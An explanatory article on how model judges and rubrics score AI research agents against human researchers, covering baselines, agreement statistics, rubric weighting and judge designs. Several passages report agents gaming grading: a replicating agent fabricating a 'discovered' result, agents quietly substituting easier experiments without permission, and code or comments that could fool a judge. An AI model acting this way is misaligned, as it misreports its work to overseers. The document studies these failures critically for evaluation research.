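# Model-based graders and rubrics used to score both AI agents and human machine-learning researchers

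## Comparing agents with human researchers when the work has no automatic score

A model-based grader is a language model that reads submitted work, applies written instructions about what good work looks like, and returns a score. AI developers and academic groups use these graders to measure how well AI agents do machine-learning research. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, writing and running code with tools. It may submit a code repository, a paper or a written idea. People produce the same kinds of work, so the scores are also used to support the bolder claim that agents match or beat human machine-learning researchers. When the scores come from a model judge (a language model together with its prompt and the program around it), that claim can be no more reliable than the judge.

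### The human baseline

Comparing agents with human researchers requires a human baseline, which is the scores of researchers who did the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing people under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Its proposed sample is a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a claim about general ability. For a claim about researchers, the sample must be made up of researchers, who are scarce and expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts for eight tasks in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of how well a model designs experiments. They had at least two experts attempt each task and used the best attempt as the baseline. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) likewise kept the best of three human attempts in *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which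 agents replicate machine-learning papers from scratch.

The best of two or three experts is harder to match than the average expert, so "matches the human baseline" can mean different things. Its meaning also depends on which AI tools the humans could use. Jaffe and Sherburn barred their experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, while Starace and colleagues let theirs use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), where the task is to build other AI agents, the two human participants per task could use Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, so the agent was compared with people who had an agent to help them. It trailed the stronger of the two people on most tasks. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, and any important difference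 between the human and AI tests. That seems a sensible minimum for research tasks too.

Agents and humans also need to be graded on the same scale. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two model judges graded the same 989 reports, all written by agents that research a question and write up the findings. The judges ranked the agents in much the same order, but one gave scores 8.0 points lower on average. If one judge had graded the agents and the other had graded a group of people, the two groups' scores could have differed by eight points even if their work was equally good. The same problem can arise when experts grade the human work and a model grades the agents' work.

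### Why model judges took over

Some tasks can be scored automatically, which puts agents and humans on a common scale. A program can measure a trained model's accuracy on held-out test data, or how long a piece of code takes to run, and the calculation is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn score submissions with a script, and Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline on that score. They note that they deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify.

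A lot of research has no adequate automatic score, including replication, in which someone rebuilds a published experiment to see whether its results hold. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents papers with one results figure removed and had them reproduce the figure. A script could compare the new curve with the old one. But in one case, the original experiment tested whether an automatic search could discover improvements to an agent, and the coding agent replicating it skipped the search and wrote in a supposedly discovered result. A matching curve would have proved nothing there, and a grader would have had to read the code to find out.

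*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a set of 93 replication tasks from fields such as photonics and chemistry, uses fixed programs to check file formats, units and numerical tolerances. A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades the requirements that call for knowledge of the field, because a simulation can run without errors and produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical system. Programs can check even less of a paper or a research idea, because no script measures whether an argument is sound or a proposal is worth a year of someone's time.

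Experts can grade work that has no automatic score, but Starace and colleagues found that grading a single replication took an expert tens of hours. Their cost comparison assumes only 12 hours at \$100 an hour, or \$1,200 per submission, compared with about \$66 for a judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini. At those rates, grading all 646 of the paper's agent runs would have cost about \$775,000 with experts and about \$43,000 with the model.

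Training requires even more grading. Falck and colleagues used their judge's grades as the reward for training a new agent. Each training step included eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and the judge graded every attempt three times. That is 240 gradings per step, with up to ten minutes allowed for each. A panel of experts could not have done this much grading, since the whole human study collected 117 rankings from 20 participants.

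### Three types of grader

Graders of replications usually work from a rubric, a written list or tree of requirements. The judge passes or fails each requirement at the bottom of the tree, called a leaf requirement, and the replication score is the weighted share that the submission satisfies. Starace and colleagues wrote 8,316 leaf requirements for 20 papers. Falck and colleagues use a coarser scheme. Their judge can rerun the submitted code, and it scores each of five broad dimensions from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. Rubrics are useful because they break one large judgement into many small ones. Small errors partly cancel when they are random, but they add up if they lean the same way.

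An automated reviewer rates a whole paper as a conference reviewer would. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a well-known example alongside a system that writes machine-learning papers by itself. The reviewer used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write five reviews, revise them over five rounds of self-criticism, and combine them into a verdict. The developers compared its verdicts on 500 papers from ICLR 2022, a large machine-learning conference, with the real decisions to accept or reject. Because this type of reviewer grades the write-up, an experiment that never ran properly lowers the paper's rating only if the problem is apparent from the text.

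Judges have the least evidence when they assess research ideas, which come without code or results. They often pick the better of two written proposals, and many such choices are combined into a ranking. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, had experts review ideas from people and from a model. Several model judges scored the same ideas and agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The paper warns against conclusions that rest mainly on model judges.

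### Measuring agreement with experts

To test a judge, researchers have an expert grade a sample of the same work. They treat the expert's grade as the correct answer, the gold label, and count how often the judge agrees. Suppose that an expert and a judge both grade 100 leaf requirements, with these invented results:

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 36 | 14 | 50 |
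| Judge: fail | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The 14 are false passes, requirements the judge passed though the submission did not meet them. The 4 are false fails, requirements the judge failed though the submission met them. Accuracy is the share of all grades that match the expert's, which is 36 + 46 out of 100, or 82%. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that were correct, which is 36 out of 50, or 72%. Recall is the share of met requirements that the judge passed, which is 36 out of 40, or 90%. This judge is lenient because it fails few met requirements but passes a fair number of unmet ones.

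F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.72 × 0.90 / (0.72 + 0.90) = 0.80. This mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a judge cannot get a high F1 by passing everything. F1 for passes does not count the 46 requirements that the judge correctly failed.

Some of the 82% would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. The judge passes 50% of requirements and the expert 40%, so if the two handed out grades at random at those rates, they would both pass 20 requirements and both fail 30, and would agree on 50 in all. Kappa is the agreement above that level as a share of what was available:

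$$\kappa = \frac{0.82 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.64$$

A value of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. On the conventional scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial".

Correlation measures whether the judge's grades rise and fall with the expert's. It is 0.65 in the table, but researchers mostly use it for scores on a longer scale. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) explains that correlation measures a linear relationship, not agreement. A judge that added ten points to every expert score would have a perfect correlation of 1. Rank correlations don't measure agreement either. Kendall's tau, a common one, is the share of pairs of items that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

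Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs that the judge orders as the expert does. The table contains 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one met and one unmet requirement. In 36 × 46 = 1,656 of them, or 69%, the judge passes the met requirement and fails the unmet one. It reverses 56 pairs and gives both requirements the same grade in the other 688. Excluding these ties raises agreement to 97%. Judges of papers and ideas often have to choose one of the two, and random guessing would then score 50%.

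Agreement for the same judge on the same set of grades can correctly be given as 0.64 or 97%, depending on the statistic, so readers need to know which statistic was used to interpret an agreement figure.

### How often experts agree with each other

Even then, the figure should be compared with the human agreement level, which is the rate at which experts agree with each other on the same grading task, because experts disagree too. This rate shows how much agreement a judge could reasonably reach when the gold labels are one person's opinion.

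Human reviewers show low agreement about papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports, from reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, that when one reviewer scored one paper above another, a different reviewer had the same preference 61.0% of the time. Whole committees agree somewhat more often. *APRES* (2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which independent committees reached opposite decisions on 25.9% of papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. The AI reviewer in *The AI Scientist* was 70% accurate, close to the 73% for human reviewers in the 2021 experiment, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different conferences' papers.

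Three papers had people evaluate research work. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled 135 attempts to find scientific laws. *DeepSurvey* (2026) had experts and a judge assess machine-written survey papers. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared the reports in each of ten pairs, which an automated research program had developed from ideas.

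| Work graded | Statistic | Expert with expert | Judge with expert | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity of proposed scientific laws | Cohen's kappa | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.82 | *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* |
| Survey papers | Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.65 | *DeepSurvey* |
| Figure replications | Kendall's tau | 0.30 | 0.19 | Falck and colleagues |
| Reports developed from ideas | Pairwise agreement | 58% | 68% | *The Alien Space of Science* |

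Falck and colleagues picked tasks on which two versions of their judge disagreed most, which helps explain the low agreement in the replication row. Two runs of the same judge agreed with each other at 0.66, far above the two humans, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The 68% in the last row is also weaker evidence than it seems. A judge that tracks the majority view will tend to agree with individual experts more often than they agree among themselves, and with only ten pairs the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

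Human graders still disagree when they use a checklist. For *ReplicatorBench* (2026), three evaluators with research experience graded 128 checkpoints from replications in social science. Their agreement was 0.591 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles more than two graders. Starace and colleagues treat the human expert as ideal when they compare graders on cost and quality, which seems too favorable given this level of agreement.

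Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts judged whether individual points in human-written peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the points, yet kappa was 0.12, which the conventional scale calls "slight". This happened because one label was much more common than the other. If the two experts used each label at similar rates, these figures imply that each used the more common label for about nine points in ten. Two people who do that will agree about 83% of the time by chance, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance. If agents' work mostly fails a rubric on which people's work splits evenly, kappa could differ between the two groups even if the judge were equally reliable on both.

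### Errors that fall on one group

A model-based judge can agree with experts as often as experts agree with each other and still be wrong about how agents compare with researchers. Agreement statistics usually pool all the graded work, so they don't show whose work the judge misgraded.

The judge in the worked table passes 50 requirements where the expert passes 40, so it scores ten points too high. If it does this for both agents and researchers, the gap between them doesn't change. But if it does this only for agents, perhaps because their code comes with tidy comments and a confident summary, agents that were really five points behind the researchers will appear five points ahead. The judge's overall accuracy could look equally good in both cases.

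Statisticians working on model judges have studied this problem in other comparisons. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers two versions of a software system. A judge that is equally accurate on both only rescales the measured difference between them, but unequal accuracy biases it, and testing on more tasks then makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on exam questions and adjusted the results for the judge's errors, assuming the judge erred equally on both. In one subject, the adjusted estimate ranked the better model lower with high confidence.

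Neither work includes human submissions. Claims comparing agents with researchers depend on whether model judges make different mistakes on the two groups' submissions and, if so, whether the difference is large enough to account for the gap in scores.

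## Rubrics that divide a replication into separate requirements

The choice of rubric can change the score gap between agents and researchers even when the judge makes no mistakes. Rubric writers choose which parts of a replication earn credit and how much each part is worth. If agents are better at some parts and people at others, two reasonable rubrics can rank the same submissions in opposite orders.

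### Writing a rubric with a paper's author

PaperBench covers 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all from the Spotlight and Oral categories for more highly rated work. Starace and colleagues left out pure theory, experiments that need several machines, and studies that depend on proprietary models or collect data from people, so the scores apply to research that one person can rebuild on one machine. The team approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

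Each rubric tree starts with a single requirement, that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. The branches below it cover the individual contributions, and the writers kept splitting them until an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf requirement in under 15 minutes. One leaf for a reinforcement learning paper requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, which sorts the rewards into 32 bins. A submission that meets every requirement under a branch satisfies the branch, so the judge only has to grade the leaves.

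Two research engineers drafted each rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and the paper's author corrected it, often over several rounds. This took weeks per paper. The author's clarifications also went into an addendum, which resolved ambiguities in the paper and marked some parts as out of scope. Agents and human participants both received the addendum. The agents did not see the rubric and had to work out from the paper what to replicate. Where necessary, the judge had a second addendum with reference information that the agents never saw.

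The rubrics range from 69 to 1,963 leaf requirements. The benchmark score is the average across papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of the length of its rubric.

### Code, execution and results

Starace and colleagues sort the leaf requirements into three types. They illustrate these types with a paper about predicting which examples a language model will forget when its developers update it.

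- **Code development:** does the source code appear to implement something correctly? One requirement asks for code that generates a particular model's predictions on a test set and scores them by exact match.
- **Execution:** did a step actually happen when the code ran? One asks whether the run evaluated a forecasting method on every model and dataset and recorded the scores.
- **Result match:** does the output agree with a finding in the paper? One asks whether removing a component of the forecasting method lowers its average score in every setup.

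To check execution and results, the researchers copy the submission to a fresh virtual machine with one GPU, run a script that every submission must include, and save the log and any files the script produces. A submission without the script scores zero on every execution and result requirement. The agents' scripts ran for 5.5 minutes on average, though the limit was 12 hours.

This separate run shows that the code works on a clean machine, and it distinguishes new outputs from numbers the agent saved earlier. It can't rule out a program that just writes out the expected numbers. When the judge grades a result, it sees the documentation, script, log and new output files, but not the rest of the source code. Such a program could therefore in principle pass the result requirements, and the judge could notice the problem only when grading the code and execution requirements.

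Using all three types of requirement gives submissions partial credit. In theory, result requirements alone would be enough, because replicating a paper means matching its results, but agents that rarely match a result would nearly all score close to zero despite their partial progress. Code requirements alone would also be enough in theory, because fully correct code produces the right results when it runs, but nobody can establish that a codebase is fully correct just by reading it. Because of partial credit, a submission can earn a good part of an experiment's marks without ever running the experiment.

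### From leaf requirements to one score

With a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0, the score of any requirement above the leaves is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i S_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of the $i$-th requirement below and $w_i$ is its weight. Repeating the calculation up to the top of the tree gives the replication score.

A requirement's weight reflects its importance relative to its neighbours, not how difficult it is to implement. A leaf's share of the final score is the product of its shares at each level. If a branch has 3 of the 10 weight points at the top level, and a leaf has 1 of the 6 points within that branch, the leaf is worth 3/10 × 1/6 = 5% of the total.

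The choice of weights can decide who wins. Suppose that a rubric gives 25% of the weight to code, 25% to execution and 50% to results. An agent writes a lot of correct-looking code but matches few results, while a human researcher writes less code and gets more of it to work. The numbers are invented:

| Requirement type | Weight | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 25% | 80% | 60% |
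| Execution | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Result match | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| **Replication score** | | **35%** | **42.5%** |

The agent's score is 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.50 × 10 = 35. The human's is 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.50 × 30 = 42.5. The human scores 7.5 points higher overall, but the agent scores higher on code alone, 80 to 60.

A much smaller change also reverses the order. If code gets 50% of the weight and results get 25%, the agent scores 52.5 and the human 50. With execution fixed at 25%, the agent leads when code gets more than 43.75%. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid". A narrow lead under one set of weights is therefore weak evidence about who did the better work.

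Reweighting the types of requirement can reverse which group scores higher only when each group leads on a different type. In PaperBench, the best human attempts scored higher than OpenAI's o1 on all three types, so reweighting would not have put o1 ahead, assuming that both sets of scores cover the same papers.

### What code-only scores leave out

The agents that Starace and colleagues tested were far better at code than at anything else. The table shows the two strongest, each with the prompting setup that suited it better in runs of up to 12 hours:

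| Requirement type | Number of leaf requirements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Result match | 566 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| **Replication score** | 8,316 | **21.0%** | **24.4%** |

Claude's scores for execution and results add up to 2.5%, so those two types of requirement contributed at most 2.5 of its 21.0 points. At least 18.5 points came from code. Since Claude passed only about a third of the code requirements, the rubrics must have given code somewhat more than half of the weight. This is a rough estimate, because the weights differ from paper to paper, but the invented agent overtook the invented human at a similar weight.

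These models date from 2024, and current agents' scores may well be less uneven. But the 2024 scores show that an agent can reach a respectable total while reproducing almost none of a paper's findings.

PaperBench also has a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code requirements. It skips the separate run, so it doesn't require a GPU, and grading costs about \$10 per paper instead of \$66. o1 scored 43.4% on this version.

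PaperBench's code-only scores correlate with its full-benchmark scores at r = 0.48, so they account for about 23% of the variation in full scores. On the fitted line, ten extra points on the code-only version correspond to 4.5 extra points on the full one. Starace and colleagues call the correlation weak and recommend the cheaper version only as a noisy first indication.

Even that may be too generous for comparisons with people. The correlation comes from one model, so it can't show whether code-only scores would rank agents and researchers correctly. The judge also agrees with experts least on code requirements. If an agent matched researchers on the code-only version, that would show it can write code that looks right to a judge. Showing that it can replicate papers would also require the other two types of requirement.

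### Rubrics written by models

Expert-written rubrics are hard to produce in bulk. Starace and colleagues spent tens of hours on each one and struggled to train other people to write them well. They also tried using models. In 2025, models such as o1 were good at explaining and summarising papers but could not write a reliable rubric from start to finish, even with a lot of work on the prompts. Models' drafts were also hard to check because the rubrics are so complex. The researchers thought that people and models might do better working together.

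By August 2026, Falck and colleagues were using model-written rubrics for every task in Replica, their collection of 310 replication tasks from 100 papers published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds and removes the figure that the agent must reproduce. The researchers then inspect the task by hand and discard it if, for example, part of the figure is still visible. The agent has an hour and one-seventh of a high-end GPU to rebuild the experiment behind the figure. If the full experiment would exceed these limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can.

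Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task from a short general prompt. It doesn't see the original figure, because the researchers wanted the rubric to focus on the paper's claims and not on axis ranges, formatting or exact values. The judge does see the figure when it grades. Every rubric covers the same five questions:

- How closely does the new figure resemble the original?
- How well do the results support the paper's claim?
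- Does the experiment implement and test what the paper describes?
- Did the agent make good use of its computing budget?
- Did the agent follow its instructions and avoid cheating?

Replica doesn't overturn the 2025 finding, because its rubrics are easier to write. Claude Opus 4.7 adapts five broad questions to a paper, whereas a PaperBench rubric needs hundreds of precise, weighted requirements. The broad questions leave more to the judge. Starace and colleagues expected this trade-off, noting that a more reliable judge can work with a less finely divided rubric.

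Averaging the five scores gives each question a weight of 20%, which is also a choice that affects who scores higher. On the training tasks, Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained with these grades, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on resemblance to the figure, support for the claim and depth of experiments, but roughly matched it on implementing the paper's method and on integrity. Putting more weight on method and integrity would have made Faraday's lead smaller. Questions that everyone does well on also narrow the gap. If two submissions are 10 points apart on average across four questions and both get full marks for integrity, their final scores are only 8 points apart.

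Faraday also had the advantage of practice with this style of grading. It never saw the rubrics, but its training rewarded whatever scored well under them. Researchers attempting the same tasks for the first time would lack that practice, which could explain some of Faraday's lead.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the combination of people and models that Starace and colleagues had suggested. In its benchmark, agents write follow-ups to 15 science papers, in directions proposed by scientists who worked on the originals. Claude Opus 5 drafted the instructions, along with rubrics in PaperBench's format, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some corrected the science, such as one that added a missing condition to a statement about when a model's built-in signal of uncertainty tracks its errors. Another replaced wording whose meaning a judge would have had to guess,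 changing improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions to a large speedup on at least four.

### How many expert criticisms a rubric covers

Lee and colleagues also measured what their rubrics missed. They gave the original papers' authors three follow-ups each, written by different agents, without saying which agent wrote which. The experts said whether each follow-up achieved its goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and how it compared with their own paper in quality and impact. The researchers split the answers into individual criticisms and counted how many had at least one matching rubric item. The table converts their percentages back into counts:

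| What the expert assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved its goal | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 (94%) |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 55 (75%) |

The rubrics did very well on what they were designed to assess, but their coverage of quality and impact is lower and much less certain, with a 95% interval from 52% to 100%. Weighting each paper equally raises this coverage to 89%, so the gaps were concentrated in the papers that drew the most criticism.

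A rubric can also cover a criticism and still lead to the wrong grade. On quality and impact, the rubrics covered 55 of the experts' 73 criticisms, but the judge's verdict matched the expert's on only 35 of those. In one case, an expert objected that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. Two rubric items addressed this, but the judge passed the paper on both because it compared the method with plenty of earlier ones. Other criticisms, such as that the papers "do not tell a story", had no matching rubric item.

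All the papers in this study were written by agents, mostly in the physical sciences, and none was a replication. A replication has a clearer target, so it should be easier to write a rubric that covers whether the attempt succeeded. The rubric can still miss other qualities. When Falck and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote four papers to comment on Faraday's replications, the researchers praised some of the work but complained about needlessly convoluted code and poor passages in the write-up. None of Replica's five questions is directly about either. If human researchers write clearer code and explanations than agents do, rubrics like these will understate the humans' lead.

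Lee and colleagues looked only at criticisms, so their figures don't show how often a rubric misses something good about a submission. This omission matters most when a submission succeeds in a way the rubric's writers didn't expect.

### Valid approaches that a rubric doesn't expect

A researcher might reproduce the reinforcement-learning paper's findings without sorting rewards into 32 bins, but the code would fail that leaf requirement. Failing it is partly fair, because the task is to rebuild the paper's experiment. A failure is harder to defend when the rubric accepts only one version of a detail that neither the paper nor the addendum specifies.

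Result requirements limit how many points an unusual but working solution loses. With the 25/25/50 weights used earlier, a submission that fails half of its code requirements because its approach is unusual, but runs properly and matches every result, scores 0.5 × 25 + 25 + 50 = 87.5. It would score 50 on the cheaper version of PaperBench, which grades only code, so that version is much harsher on such solutions.

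If the original finding is wrong, a careful replication that contradicts it fails the result requirements, because meeting them means matching the paper's results. Falck and colleagues expect this problem to matter more if they expand Replica beyond well-known papers, and say they would then need judges that can recognise results that don't replicate.

The scientists' edits in *Into the Unknown* suggest that model-written rubrics can be too narrow, which could cause sound work to fail. Claude Opus 5 drafted one rubric that required a particular software setting. The scientist replaced this with the underlying physical condition, that an isolated atom has zero energy, so that other ways of meeting it would also pass. The scientist also broadened the rubric's criterion on whether the method had a basis in one specialised literature to include physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

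Lee and colleagues reduce the problem further by telling agents in advance every condition they must meet and which choices they can make themselves. PaperBench and Replica keep their rubrics hidden, which makes it harder to tailor a submission to the rubric but means that a submission can fail because of an unstated preference.

Lee and colleagues combine the grades much more strictly. Their main measure requires a submission to pass every item, and none of the 135 submissions did. In 128 of them, files or records such as a timestamped plan were inadequate. Under this rule, one unreasonable item is enough to fail good work. Suppose a rubric has 50 items and each wrongly fails a sound submission 1% of the time, independently. Only about 61% of sound submissions would pass all 50, whereas averaging the items would lower the expected score by just one point.

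None of these three works compared how often agents and researchers lose marks for valid alternatives. Researchers probably lose more, but this is speculative.

Human researchers bring methods and tools from their own work. Starace and colleagues assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about replicating, so participants would often know another way to do what a rubric asks. Agents also depart from rubrics, but often in ways that deserve to lose marks. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 agent runs and found 21 in which the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower goal.

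Who wrote the rubric may also matter. A paper's author is likely to list the steps the original team took, while a model may list the steps a model would take. Agents built on similar models would then meet the rubric's requirements more easily than people would.

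## How a model judge grades a replication, and how well it matches experts

A well-written rubric still produces a wrong score if the judge applies it badly. For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues built SimpleJudge, a program that gives a language model selected files and asks it to grade one leaf requirement at a time. Replica's judge is a coding agent that explores the whole submission and can run it. Both teams compared their judge with human experts, but both comparisons leave large gaps.

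### Grading one leaf requirement with SimpleJudge

SimpleJudge takes five steps to grade a requirement, such as the one that the reinforcement-learning code sort rewards into 32 bins, and it can make a mistake at any of them. Starace and colleagues tested only the final grades, so the errors suggested here for individual steps are conjecture unless another study supports them.

SimpleJudge first filters files by type. For a code requirement like this one, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders such as those holding installed packages. For a result requirement, it keeps documentation and text files that are likely to contain tables of numbers, but only if the reproduction run created or changed them. This filter could hide valid evidence, so a submission that saved its results only as images, without printing the numbers in the log, might fail result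 requirements it had met.

If the remaining files fit in the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, SimpleJudge includes them all. Otherwise the model ranks the files by relevance, and SimpleJudge adds up to ten, most relevant first, until the space runs out. The ranking prompt contains the paper, the requirement and the file names, but not the files' contents. If the binning code is in a file with an uninformative name, the model could rank that file too low for SimpleJudge to include it.

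Something similar seems to have happened in *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents analyse biological images. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, could decline to grade an item and did so 20% of the time. An expert could grade 163 of those items (63%), probably by opening files that the judge had not received, and passed 96 of them. SimpleJudge can't decline to grade an item. If the *BIABench* judge had been forced to fail every item it could not settle, it would have wrongly failed those 96, or 59% of the items the expert graded.

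SimpleJudge then assembles the main prompt from the paper, the addenda, the selected files, the reproduction script, the requirement to grade, and some of the preceding requirements for context. For execution and result requirements, it adds the log. SimpleJudge processes about 50 million tokens of input per submission, or roughly 120,000 for each leaf requirement, so the model may have to find a few decisive lines in a prompt the length of a novel. Whoever wrote the files may also have claimed, in comments or documentation, that everything works. Starace and colleagues did not test whether such claims affect the grades, and they call for stress tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

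In the fourth step, the model is prompted to reason about the grade by describing a correct implementation, comparing the files with that description, and then deciding. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, inspected wrong decisions of this kind by leading models and found two main patterns. Sometimes a judge accepts partial evidence as proof that a requirement is fully met. In the binning example, it might pass code that rescales and multiplies the rewards but never rounds them down. At other times a judge adds a condition that the requirement doesn't contain, such as a separate, named function for the binning.

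A judge that only reads code can also miss bugs. For example, if the bins are numbered 0 to 31, the formula in the requirement puts a reward of exactly 1 into bin 32, which doesn't exist. The judge could easily overlook this, but running the code with that reward would expose it.

Finally, a second model, GPT-4o, reads the judge's answer and extracts a score of 0 or 1, a short explanation and a flag for whether the answer contained a valid score. An error in extracting the score would change the grade even if the judge's reasoning was good, but such errors are probably rare because it is easy to find a stated verdict in a short text.

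### The cost of grading requirements separately

With o3-mini, each of these grades costs about 16 cents, and an average rubric has 416 leaf requirements, so the total is \$66 per submission. The model processes about 25 input tokens for every output token, and much of the input is the same paper and files repeated from one grade to the next. One way to save money is to grade several requirements at once.

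Starace and colleagues tried this by cutting off the rubric tree at a chosen depth and having the judge give everything below the cut a single score between 0 and 1. On one submission, cutting at depth three reduced the cost to a tenth, and the total score stayed close to the score from grading every leaf. They call this result preliminary and report cases where the method performed poorly. A similar total on one submission is weak evidence because errors in different branches can cancel out.

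Peng and colleagues tested a different shortcut, in which the judge covers several requirements in one call but still grades each separately. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing an agent's output with one requirement and a human label for whether the output met it. The outputs are either research reports, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or records of coding agents at work, averaging about 49,400. The researchers tested this batching with six models on a fifth of the benchmark.

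Batching made little consistent difference for the reports. For the coding records, every model became less accurate once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points. A replication is more like the coding records, since its evidence is long and spread over many places. So SimpleJudge's expensive approach of grading each leaf in its own call seems justified until someone shows that newer models can handle batches of replication requirements.

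### A judge that can run the code

Falck and colleagues built Replica's judge from GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The judge works in the same environment as the agent it grades, with the same tools and computing resources. It also has the paper, the original figure, the code and its revision history, and a full record of what the agent did. It investigates for up to ten minutes before scoring the rubric's five questions.

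This design avoids several of SimpleJudge's weak points. The judge can open a second file when the first one refers to it, so it doesn't depend on a ranking of file names. It can also test a suspicious function or check whether a plotted curve comes from the experiment. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges on tasks such as web search and operating graphical interfaces, reports that judges that can act as agents outperform judges that only read.

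However, the judge can usually rerun only part of a long experiment, because it has ten minutes and Replica's agents have an hour for each experiment. It also chooses what to inspect, so two runs may examine different things. This could explain some of the variation between its scores, although Falck and colleagues did not separate the causes. The record of the agent's work can help the judge find cheating that isn't visible in the final code, but it also contains the agent's own account of why each decision was sensible, which the judge might accept too readily.

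The researchers average several gradings of the same attempt to reduce random variation. To measure the benefit, they scored 128 attempts eight times each and calculated how much of the variation between attempts at the same task came from the judge's inconsistency. They repeated this with a simpler judge that used the same model but one general prompt for every task. The simpler judge needed eight gradings per attempt to get the noise as low as the rubric judge did with three.

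### How well SimpleJudge matched experts

To test SimpleJudge, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval, a collection of partial replications of five papers. Four of the papers come from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some of the replications started from scratch, and others started from the original authors' code, which is often incomplete or contains bugs. Human experts graded every leaf requirement, and their grades serve as the gold labels. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the papers:

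| Judge model | Cost per paper | Overall | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | \$0 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | \$8 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | \$120 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini | \$66 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| o1 | \$830 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini because o1 costs over twelve times as much and is barely better. Random guessing scores almost 0.5, so o3-mini's 0.83 is about two-thirds of the way from guessing to a perfect score. On code requirements, it gets only halfway. This matters because the agents in PaperBench earned most of their points on code requirements.

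Results may be easier to grade than code because the judge mostly compares numbers and trends in the output with those in the paper, whereas for code it must decide whether a program it can't run is correct. However, the 0.94 for results is probably based on fairly few grades. In the rubric for one of the JudgeEval papers, only 13 of the 361 leaf requirements concern results, so one extra mistake on those 13 would lower the judge's accuracy on a submission's results by almost eight points.

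Overall, o3-mini's accuracy is also 83%, which means about 71 wrong grades on an average rubric. If the wrong grades carry similar weight, the replication score will be about right when they are split evenly between false passes and false fails, and 17 points too high when all 71 are false passes. The published averages don't show how the errors are split on any one submission.

Starace and colleagues don't report how often JudgeEval's human graders agreed with each other, so some of the judge's apparent errors could be mistakes in the gold labels. If the graders were wrong about 5% of requirements, even a perfect judge would reach only 95% accuracy. Starace and colleagues also don't say whether agents or people wrote the replications, or give separate results for the two groups, so JudgeEval can't show whether SimpleJudge grades agents' and people's work alike.

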